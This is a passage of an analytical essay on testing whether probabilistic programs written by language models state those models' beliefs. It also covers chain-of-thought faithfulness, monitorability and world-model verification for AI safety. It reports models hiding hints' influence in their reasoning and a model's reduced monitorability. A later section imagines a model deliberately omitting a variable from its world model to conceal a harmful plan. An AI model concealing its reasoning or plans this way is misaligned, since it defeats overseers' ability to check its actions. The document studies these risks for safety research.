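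A program's score also needs a baseline, because anyone who knows about weather could guess that the model thinks rain usually wets a path. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models guess a model's next answer before and after they see its explanation, and counts only the improvement. A program could be scored in the same way, by how much seeing it improves guesses about the model's answers. In the Model Olympics, Wong and colleagues compared both the programs and Llama's own answers with people's judgments, but did not compare the programs with Llama's answers.

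Asking a model to make decisions is an especially good test, because it might state one probability and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model had information that is missing from its stated probability and would also be missing from a program built on it.

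The researchers tried this with four medical tasks and four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of task and model failed, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability when predicting who was ill reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The researchers also checked whether a higher stated probability consistently moved the model's choices towards a diagnosis. This pattern was clear in nine combinations, clearly absent in one, and in between for the other six.

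Yamin and colleagues caution that passing their two checks would not have proved that a model states what it believes. A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first check. A model that passed both checks would be indistinguishable, on those cases, from some roughly rational decision maker who held the stated belief, but it might still be deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

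### Rewording and resampling

The next test checks whether the language model has one stable belief for the program to state. The inspector asks the model each question several times and in several wordings, and has it write the program several times. If its answers for the probability of rain range from 0.2 to 0.4, a program that gives 0.3 is about as close as any program could get, and matching a single answer to three decimal places only fits noise.

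Yamin and colleagues tested whether models change their stated probabilities when told that a squared-error rule will score the answer. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed substantially more. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about a fact.

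One test is to have the model write the program many times and compare the drafts. If wetness depends on rain in all twenty drafts, and the probability of rain is always near 0.3, that is evidence of something stable. If eight of the twenty have a different structure, nobody should present one draft as the model's belief. But stability can also come from habit or from the prompt, as it probably did in the Model Olympics, where every prompt contained worked examples.

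### Why ordinary questions are not enough

A program can pass both tests with its arrows backwards. Here is another program about the garden path:

```
wet  = flip(0.34)
rain = flip(0.794)   if wet
       flip(0.045)   otherwise
```

In this program, wetness comes first and causes rain. Its probabilities are calculated from the original program by Bayes' rule, so both programs give rain and a wet path together a probability of 0.27, rain and a dry path 0.03, a wet path without rain 0.07, and neither 0.63. The answer to any question about what an observer might see depends only on these four probabilities, so no number of such questions, however worded, would distinguish the two programs.

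The two programs give different results when someone intervenes. Suppose a neighbour wets the path with a hose. As with the dust and the cough in the first section, we set `wet` to true and leave everything before it unchanged. The probability of rain stays at 0.3 in the original program but rises to about 0.794 in the reversed one.

One such question doesn't settle the program's structure either. In a third program, a hidden weather front decides both rain and wetness, with the same four probabilities, and neither affects the other. Using the hose leaves the probability of rain at 0.3 in that program as well. To distinguish it from the original, we have to ask what would happen if we made it rain, for example by seeding the clouds.

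| | Rain causes wetness | Wetness causes rain | A hidden cause sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Wet path | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Rain, after someone sees a wet path | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Rain, after someone hoses the path | 0.300 | 0.794 | 0.300 |
| Wet path, after someone makes it rain | 0.900 | 0.340 | 0.340 |

The reversed program looks absurd because readers already know how rain works. In a program about low morale and late deliveries at a warehouse, a reader might not notice that the arrow was reversed.

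### Hypothetical changes

The third test is therefore to ask the language model about interventions and compare its answers with the program's. One can ask what would happen if someone hosed the path, which measures what the model reports. To measure what the model does, one can start a new conversation, describe a path that someone has hosed, and ask for the probability of rain without mentioning that anything has changed.

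What a program states can differ from what the language model believes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question actually affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implies it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming an edit that would actually change their own decision. It also found that one style of prompt made these explanations look more human but made them less accurate. The paper treats such explanations as useful evidence about behaviour, but not as direct access to the model's reasoning.

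The best evidence that programs can fail at this stage comes from *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), which tested simulators that language models had written for loan applications, a pharmacy, a factory and a computer cluster. Such programs are usually checked for agreement with observations, by testing whether they reproduce recorded history. The paper also tested them on what-if questions with known answers. Programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 277 of these wrong, or 4.4% of those they answered. In 207 of the 277 cases, the program had reproduced the relevant record exactly.

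In one loan process, every applicant on record had spent exactly one day on a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but used one day for everybody, so it got the whole history right. When a question changed an applicant's time to one second, the program still added a full day. Most of the errors, 195 of the 277, came from questions that changed how often a decision sends cases down one route or another, because those probabilities never vary in the records. For one such question, all six programs that the two Claude models had written for that process on one platform gave the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds instead of the correct 207,014.

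The researchers' remedy could also work for beliefs. Their software, Vouch, changes one input and checks that the outputs that should change do, and that nothing before the changed input does. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It let through only five of the 277 wrong answers while accepting an answer to 80% of the questions. In the garden path example, hosing the ground today should not alter the language model's probability that it rained yesterday, whatever that probability is.

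This study judged programs against the written rules of each process, so it mainly tested fidelity to the text, but one comparison bears on fidelity to the language model. Haiku also read the rules and records and answered the questions without a program. The published percentages imply that it agreed with about 74% of the programs' answers, and that where the two differed, the program was right about 85% of the time. Accurate programs therefore often gave a different answer from the one a language model would have given. The comparison is an imperfect test of whether programs state their model's beliefs, because Haiku gave all the direct answers while Sonnet wrote some of the programs, and the questions required careful calculation more than background beliefs.

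We can also test a program by removing evidence. In the medical program, a cough raises the probability of a cold from 0.20 to 0.89. Suppose a language model also answers 0.89 for a coughing patient, but still answers 0.85 when we delete the cough from the description. The program matches the model's first answer but greatly overestimates the cough's effect on it.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is when one language model stands in for another. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's log-odds changed. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers and 0.45 between their responses to the deletions. A program could do better or worse than these surrogates, which were all language models, but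 one that passes only the first two tests may well share a model's answers for different reasons.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations in general by whether they help someone predict how an edit would affect a model's answer. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that called the function `randomNum` with the parameters `max` and `min`, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it gave the wrong range in one of 30, so the original names had misled it.

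They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversations and proposed edits, and asked whether each edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for just 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A probabilistic program consists largely of such links, so it would be worth testing whether giving Claude a program improves its predictions.

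A program that passes this test has the right causal arrows, as far as one can tell from the model's answers. The model may still compute those answers quite differently from the program. It may answer 0.3 to the hose question because its training text never describes hoses causing rain, or because rain and sprinklers are a standard example in textbooks on causality. Questions about an invented machine would be harder to answer from memory.

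### Changing the activations

To test whether the program shares its structure with the network, researchers have to intervene inside the network. They would first need to find activations that represent the probability of rain, which is difficult for the reasons described two sections ago, and then change them so that the model behaves as if that probability were 0.6. According to the program, the probability of a wet path should then rise from 0.34 to 0.58, and the probability of rain after someone sees a wet path should rise from 0.794 to 0.931. The probability of a wet path given rain should stay at 0.9. If all this happens, and a matching change to wetness does not affect the probability of rain, the parts of the program correspond to parts of the network's computation.

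The last condition is hard to test because activations that represent a wet path might affect the network in either of two ways. They might act like a hose wetting the path, which shouldn't make rain more probable, or like news that someone has seen a wet path, in which case the original program predicts that rain should become more probable. We can't tell from a single change whether the program is wrong or we have misread the activations. The researchers would have to compare its effect with the effects of sentences about a hose and sentences about a puddle.

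Looking for a resemblance can't replace the intervention, at least between language models. Chlenski and colleagues found that the attention patterns of the median pair of open models had a squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.5% of the variation in how another responded to deleted sentences.

Even if a program passed every test, the result would cover only the variables and questions that the researchers tried. It also would not show whether the network normally relies on this structure or uses it only in conversations like those in the tests. No study in this line of work has changed a language model's activations to test a program that the model wrote. The interventions on Othello-GPT and on belief states have the right form, but the researchers already knew the board or the process.

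### A different translator

All of these tests need a control, such as a program that another model writes from the same instructions. Suppose that model A's program predicts A's answers with an average error of 0.05, model B's program predicts A's answers with an average error of 0.06, and a program that always answers one half has an average error of 0.25. Then nearly all of the agreement between A and its program comes from what both models know about the world, or from the instructions, and very little of it is specific to A.

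Chlenski and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.66 between Llama 3-8B's and GPT-4o's answers over all questions. The figure fell to 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false", so much of the agreement had come from both models getting the question right. What language models say about themselves is also generic, according to the subtitle of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026).

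The most informative questions are therefore those that A answers wrongly, or at least unusually. One example is DeepSeek's mistake about the slowly charged battery, described in the previous section. A program that reproduced this mistake would be evidence of what DeepSeek believes, whereas any competent author could have written one that gave the correct answer.

A variant of the control separates the beliefs from the translation. Model A describes the situation in English, and both A and B turn that description into code. For example, Llama's code uses 0.7 for Kay's injured shoulder. If another model reads Llama's description of the injury and writes 0.9, the number came from the translator, not the description. If both write 0.7, the number might be a belief they share or just one that programmers often use, and we would have to ask Llama separately how much an injury matters.

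### Evidence from written reasoning

Researchers have also tested the chain of thought a model writes before answering, which, like such a program, is supposed to explain the model's answers. The usual experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought describes the hint's influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

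Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence but suppress mention of it, although final answers are also shorter and so have less room for such details. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

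A model can mention a hint without being influenced by it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up the hint only in a final check, after reaching its answer another way, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the reasoning many times from different points to find where the hint shifts the answer. The influence might, for example, be a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of which mentions the hint.

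A newer model can be harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out from the first model's chain of thought what it did or why. In some of the tests, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluators add something such as a hint, and the monitor has to decide whether it affected the answer.

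Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when the chains were longer, but it persisted in two sets of tests. OpenAI found that the added material in those tests shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In one of the two sets, on health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than Sol's did. Nobody had told the model to hide anything, and OpenAI does not treat these results as proof of deliberate concealment.

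Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed some safety researchers. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning no longer appears in words.

### How far the comparison with programs holds

A program and a chain of thought are both texts that a language model produces, and training has shaped both to look sensible to a reader. The hint experiment can also be applied directly to programs. Suppose we add to the prompt that a professor puts the chance of rain at 80%, and the language model's answer rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The garden-path program has no variable for the professor's opinion, so it omits something that affects the answer. The program may still be a fine statement of what the model believes about weather when nobody has offered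 an opinion, but it is an incomplete account of why the model answers as it does.

In one respect, a program is in a weaker position than a chain of thought. A language model computes its answer partly from its chain of thought, so that text can influence the answer. A program the model writes in one conversation cannot influence an answer it gives in another, so even a perfect match between them would have to come from a common source in the weights.

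In another respect, a program is easier to test than a chain of thought. OpenAI needed a second language model to judge what Astra's reasoning implied, and some of the apparent differences between Astra and Sol turned out to be that model's mistakes. A computer can calculate what a program implies about the hose, so nobody has to interpret it. A program can leave things out, as a chain of thought can, but it gives a number for every question about the variables it includes, and each of those numbers can turn out to be wrong.

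### Running the program

A simple way to make the boldest claim true is to have the system run the program and report its output as the answer. Changing `flip(0.3)` to `flip(0.5)` then changes the reported probability of rain too. Young describes an older framework, Faithful CoT, that works this way. A language model translates the question into Python or a logical language, and the code produces the answer, so the explanation is faithful by construction. Young adds that this does not extend to open-ended questions that cannot be put into symbols.

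However, the system that uses the program is the language model, program and interpreter combined. Giving the language model access to the program isn't enough, because it may not run the program or may ignore the result. In one part of their study, Abdul-Muumin and colleagues asked language models to judge whether a simulator's answer was right, letting them run the simulator first. Haiku ran it in only 41.8% of cases and Sonnet in 11 of 50, and they judged the rest by reading.

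The language model's weights are also unchanged. If the garden-path program runs inside a weather service, the service will keep the chance of rain at 0.3 after someone hoses the path. Without the program, the same language model might give 0.3 or 0.794, and we would have to query it to find out which.

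## What would the program let an inspector see?

A program that does not match its language model's beliefs may still be worth reading. It states assumptions about a situation, and people can question those assumptions without knowing anything about neural networks. The canoe-racing program that Wong and colleagues print as an example is short enough to go through line by line. In plainer notation, its main part is:

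```
group(athlete)    = weak, average or strong, with probabilities
                    weak_prior, average_prior, strong_prior
strength(athlete) = a value near the middle of the group

low_effort(athlete, race) = flip(0.05)   if strength > strong_threshold
                            flip(0.8)    if strength < weak_threshold
                            flip(0.2)    otherwise

speed(athlete, race) = strength × effort / average_effort
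team_speed           = average speed of the team
```

### The canoe race, line by line

In the program, athletes differ only in strength, which stays the same all day, and in effort, which is set anew for each race. There is no variable for wind, steering, the boat, or how well two people paddle in time. The program also doesn't model fatigue, so an athlete is as fresh in the third race of the day as in the first. An inspector can find these omissions only by comparing the program with what they already know about canoeing. The code doesn't record why a variable is missing. The language model may have treated wind as irrelevant, or it may have followed the worked examples in its prompt.

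The program makes the direction of cause easier to see. In it, strength affects effort, but effort never affects strength. If a coach turns a weak athlete into an average one, the program predicts that the chance of a low effort will fall from 80% to 20%. Someone might object that motivation makes people both train harder and race harder. In a program built on that idea, extra strength alone would leave effort unchanged. The disagreement is over one causal link, from strength to effort, and race results before and after a training course could help to settle it.

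In the program, an athlete just below `weak_threshold` slacks four times as often as an almost equally strong athlete just above it. Few people would defend this jump if asked, and the English description that the language model wrote beforehand doesn't include it.

### Changing one number

An inspector can also change a number and run the program again, which shows how much each assumption matters. Wong and colleagues print the names of the group priors and thresholds without their values. For illustration, suppose that 25% of athletes are weak, 50% average and 25% strong, and that the thresholds fall exactly between the groups. Spectators then see an athlete called Robin make a low effort in one race. The probability that Robin is weak is

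(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.64

The program therefore treats a single half-hearted race as strong evidence of weakness. No line of the code states this, and a reader who thinks the three effort probabilities look reasonable may still find the conclusion surprising. The same calculation with one assumption changed at a time gives:

| Change to the program | Chance that Robin is weak |
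|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Strong athletes slack 10% of the time, not 5% | 62% |
| Weak athletes slack 40% of the time, not 80% | 47% |
| Only 10% of athletes are weak and 10% strong | 33% |
| Everyone slacks 20% of the time | 25% |

Doubling the 5% hardly matters here, so an inspector with limited time should ask for evidence about the 80% first. The order can change for a different question. For example, the same doubling raises the chance that Robin is strong from 4% to 8%.

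### Comparing two programs

Suppose that language model A writes the canoe program above, while model B writes one in which everyone slacks 20% of the time and only 10% of athletes are weak and 10% strong. After Robin's poor effort, A's program gives a 64% chance that Robin is weak and B's gives 10%. To locate the disagreement, an inspector can exchange one part at a time:

| | A's groups (25%, 50%, 25%) | B's groups (10%, 80%, 10%) |
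|---|---|---|
| A's rule for effort | 64% | 33% |
| B's rule for effort | 25% | 10% |

Both differences matter, but we can't say exactly how much of the gap each one causes. Using B's rule for effort in A's program lowers the answer by 39 percentage points, while using A's rule in B's program raises it by only 23. The rule has a larger effect when it applies to more weak athletes.

The comparison is harder when the programs use different names and units. Wong and colleagues print parts of two tug-of-war programs. Effort runs from 0 to 1 in the first and is a percentage in the second, which is about Kay's injured shoulder. That difference doesn't affect any prediction, but the two also calculate a team's pull differently, and that does matter. The first program adds up the members' pulls, as the description of the sport required. In the English text behind Kay's program, a team's pull is the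 average of its members' pulls, which is wrong because it gives two people no advantage over one person of the same strength.

A difference between two programs suggests where two language models might differ, but the translation may have introduced it. To find out, the inspector would have to ask both models the question about Robin directly, with the precautions from the previous section.

### Names and reasons

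The language model's choices of variables and numbers come without much justification. The English text behind the canoe program links effort to strength on the grounds that stronger athletes "probably tend to be more likely to put in extra effort", which only restates the assumption. It doesn't explain why the figure for weak athletes is 80% and not 40%, although that choice moved the answer about Robin by 17 points. The system also discards seven of its eight background descriptions, so someone who sees only the finished program can't tell whether those seven made effort depend on strength. Keeping them would help, since an assumption that appears in one of eight descriptions deserves more suspicion than one that appears in all of them.

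Names can mislead as well. In one of the tug-of-war programs, the line for strength is essentially

```
strength(player) = gaussian(strength_average, strength_variance)
```

The programming language, WebPPL, treats the second number as the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. An inspector who wants a standard deviation of 20 might trust the name and enter the variance, 400. With a mean of 50, 45% of players would then have a strength of exactly zero, because the program replaces negative values with zero. The function for inexperience in Quinn's program has a similarly misleading name.

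Readers depend heavily on names, so such errors are easy to miss. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024) tested whether names help people understand computer-written code. The researchers divided 36 engineering students who knew Python between two studies, one of which measured how quickly and accurately the students could explain pieces of code. In the baseline condition, there were some questions that nobody could answer. If good names can make code like this understandable, a plausible but wrong name can presumably make a reader confident in a wrong explanation. One precaution is to replace every name with a letter and have a second person work out what the program does.

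### How well people understand probabilistic models

Reading a probabilistic program also requires some understanding of distributions. *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (Taka, Stein and Williamson, 2022) tested this with plots instead of code. The 26 participants did not need a background in statistics. After watching training videos, each person answered 19 multiple-choice questions about three models. The plots showed samples from each model's prior, and participants had to work out which variables were related and how. Half saw fixed plots. The others could select a range of values for one variable and watch the distributions of the rest change, which amounts to conditioning the model by hand.

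The first model was a temperature with a normal distribution, where one variable set the average and another the uncertainty. Both groups did well on it. The second model was

```
random_number = uniform(a - c, a + c)
```

Here `a` sets the middle of the range and `c` sets half its width. Both groups did poorly on the questions about this one short line. They also struggled with the last two questions about the third model, in which some variables determined the distributions of others. The canoe program has a similar chain, from group to strength to effort to speed.

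Interaction helped most on these harder structures. For example, people who saw only fixed plots were worse at recognising that one variable in the second model was unrelated to the random number, perhaps because the cone-shaped cloud of points looked like a relationship. On one question about the third model, however, the interactive group was noticeably more confident but no more accurate, which would be a problem in an inspector.

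The study had 13 people in each group, too few to give precise rates, and the participants did not see the code. Taka and colleagues consider code and formulas the most informative description of a model, but expect people without statistical training to struggle with them. The results suggest that inspectors should read a program and also run it under different conditions, as in the calculations about Robin.

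Longer programs are harder to inspect. Five variables form 10 pairs that an arrow could connect, and 50 variables form 1,225. To check whether the program has left out a dependency, an inspector must consider every pair, including pairs that never appear together in the code.

An inspector might also have many programs to read. With ten simulated participants for each of 45 stories, the Model Olympics required 450 programs. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 150 hours, and the inspector would still have to read a new program for the next story.

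### What is interpretable by design

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong and colleagues call their framework "interpretable by design", meaning that it builds world models people can see, edit and constrain, and calculates its answers from those models. They contrast this with explaining a hidden computation afterwards.

The claim is justified for the system as a whole. When Church computes a 23.90% chance that Gabe beats Josh, an inspector can read the tug-of-war program and the conditions that produced the figure. One could call that figure the system's belief about Gabe. But it may not be the belief of the language model that translated the sentences, and the framework doesn't make that model's weights easier to interpret.

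Wong and colleagues treat how the language model itself works as an open question. They expect that any system that reasons well about language must carry out computations of this kind, openly or not, and suggest using explicit programs as hypotheses about what happens inside a language model. An inspector can read the program to learn why the system predicted a win for Josh, but would be testing a hypothesis when using it to explain the language model.

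### Checking plans against a world model

Some AI safety researchers want explicit world models for a different purpose, to check what an AI system is about to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals with three components. A world model predicts the consequences of the system's outputs. A safety specification states which consequences are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The paper argues that tests alone cannot provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system might behave differently when it detects a test.

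As a small illustration, suppose an AI system plans outings for a canoe club, and the club accepts at most a 1% chance that a canoe capsizes. The world model is:

```
windy    = flip(0.1)
capsizes = flip(0.05)    if windy
           flip(0.002)   otherwise
```

The chance of capsizing is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.002, or 0.68%, so the verifier approves the outing. If the wind blew on 20% of days, the chance would be 1.16% and the verifier would reject the outing.

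Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs as one way to produce the world model, and cite *From Word Models to World Models* as an example. They find this approach attractive because the language model does most of the work of building the world model, and because the resulting program may be readable by default, since language models learn to program from code that people wrote. They see predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

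They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A neural network that simulates the world but can't be read by people is at level 1. At level 2, a learned model generates causal models, and researchers test whether the learned model gives enough weight to those that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models fully. Programs from a language model could be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Thorough checking may be hard, given that participants in Taka's study had trouble with a model that fits on one line.

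Even without a perfect audit, people could dispute the program's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers in other dangerous industries must state every assumption behind their claim that a system is safe, and regulators or the public can then dispute it. The canoe club's members, for example, could dispute an assumption about how often it is windy even if they know nothing about AI.

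### Uncertainty about the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world may be too complicated for any such model to be accurate enough. In this Bayesian treatment, if the evidence gives a 70% chance that wind is present on 10% of days and a 30% chance that the figure is 20%, the average risk of capsizing is 0.82%, and the verifier still approves. To apply this on a large scale, one could train a neural network to draw whole theories in proportion to their probability given the data, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues connect with the work of their co-author Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI, the more recent proposal from Bengio's organisation LawZero, continues this line of work.

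When nobody can put a probability on the alternatives, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the verifier can require the plan to be safe under every one of them. If the share of windy days could be anything up to 20%, the worst case is 1.16%, and the club must stay ashore. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both readably and accurately. However, the verifier then also rejects many plans that would have been safe.

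Neither treatment covers a possibility that nobody has written down. If the author forgot the wind and wrote `capsizes = flip(0.002)`, the verifier would approve every outing, and its calculation would be correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

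(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. That drop is a reason to approve plans for short periods, as they also recommend. But ε is a claim about how well the program matches the world, and an inspector can't determine it by reading the program.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the objection. The first is that the most alarming scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only if accurate prediction were possible. This suggests that accurate world models can exist, but not that they can be readable. A dangerous system might predict well with weights that nobody can interpret, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability. The second reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least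 makes them explicit. This is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, although a formal proof may also make people trust them more than they should.

Later work treats errors in the world model as a problem throughout a system's life. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, which cites 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Mistakes in the observations, the memory or the predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a formal, analysable abstraction of it, so that they can detect and correct deviations as they act. The paper is a research agenda that draws on partial results, such as methods for measuring how much accuracy the abstraction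 loses.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to hand control to a simpler backup when it finds them. Suppose five of the club's first hundred outings ended in a capsize. Under the wind program, the chance of that many capsizes would have been less than 0.1%, so the club should stop using it. Such monitoring works for frequent, survivable mishaps but gives little warning of a disaster that happens only once.

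### A program with something to hide

The errors described so far are unintentional, but a language model with a harmful aim could write a program that looks reasonable and deliberately omit the variable that would expose its plan. If it wanted the club to go out in a gale, for example, it could leave out the wind. It could also write an accurate program but act on other information, and then reading the program would not reveal the plan.

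Some parts of the proposal are well protected against a dishonest author. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however long it is and whoever produced it. A false proof would fail this check. No such check exists for the world model, because a program that leaves out wind is just as valid as one that includes it. Finding the omission takes someone who knows about canoeing, or a record of past outings.

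An inspector can't rely much on a program's comments and labels. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiment, training on the score was enough to produce a bonus misleadingly labelled "regularisation", without any plan to deceive.

A search for good plans can exploit errors without any intention to hide them. Suppose the planning system considers 1,000 possible outings, and the program badly underestimates the danger of ten. A random choice would be one of those ten 1% of the time. But if the system picks the outing that the program rates as safest, and the underestimate puts those ten at the top, it will pick one of them every time. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar effect for safety specifications as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In the formula above, ε must therefore hold for the plan the system chooses, which may be much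 less favourable than the average plan.

As a partial defence, a different language model could write the world model before anyone has proposed a plan, so that it would lack the information to pick a useful omission. Several models could also write programs independently, and inspectors could concentrate on variables that appear in only some of the programs. Comparing programs would help much less with shared mistakes, and the models may well share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

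### Auditing the program or the language model

An inspector needs to know what the program does in the system. If the club uses the wind program to decide whether canoes go out, the 5% in the code determines the decision, and correcting that figure corrects the decision. The result would be the same if the language model that wrote the program were no longer available. The audit must still cover the inputs, because a language model may translate "a bit breezy" into `windy = false`.

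If a language model plans the outings and the program only checks them, the program has to match the world but need not match the planner's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. The planner might consider an outing safe for absurd reasons, but the check still works as long as the club cancels every outing that fails it and the program is right about wind and canoes.

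If the language model instead makes the decision and then writes a program to explain it, correcting the 5% would change only the explanation. The inspector then needs evidence that the program matches the language model, which is the hardest standard to test.

Some safety requirements depend on evidence of what a system believes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI system must never give advice that it believes to be harmful. Under this rule, nobody has to predict every consequence of the advice, but verifying compliance would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which they describe as difficult for black-box models. A program that the system wrote on request would not be enough. The same problem arises when a company wants to know whether a language model is trustworthy in general, in tasks for which nobody has written a world model.

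They also mention that it might be possible to extract the system's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) in a readable form and prove that it is safe. This would audit the network itself and would not require a separate world model. They suspect that this would often be harder, because a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, nobody has managed to explain how to play chess well in the single page that its rules take up.
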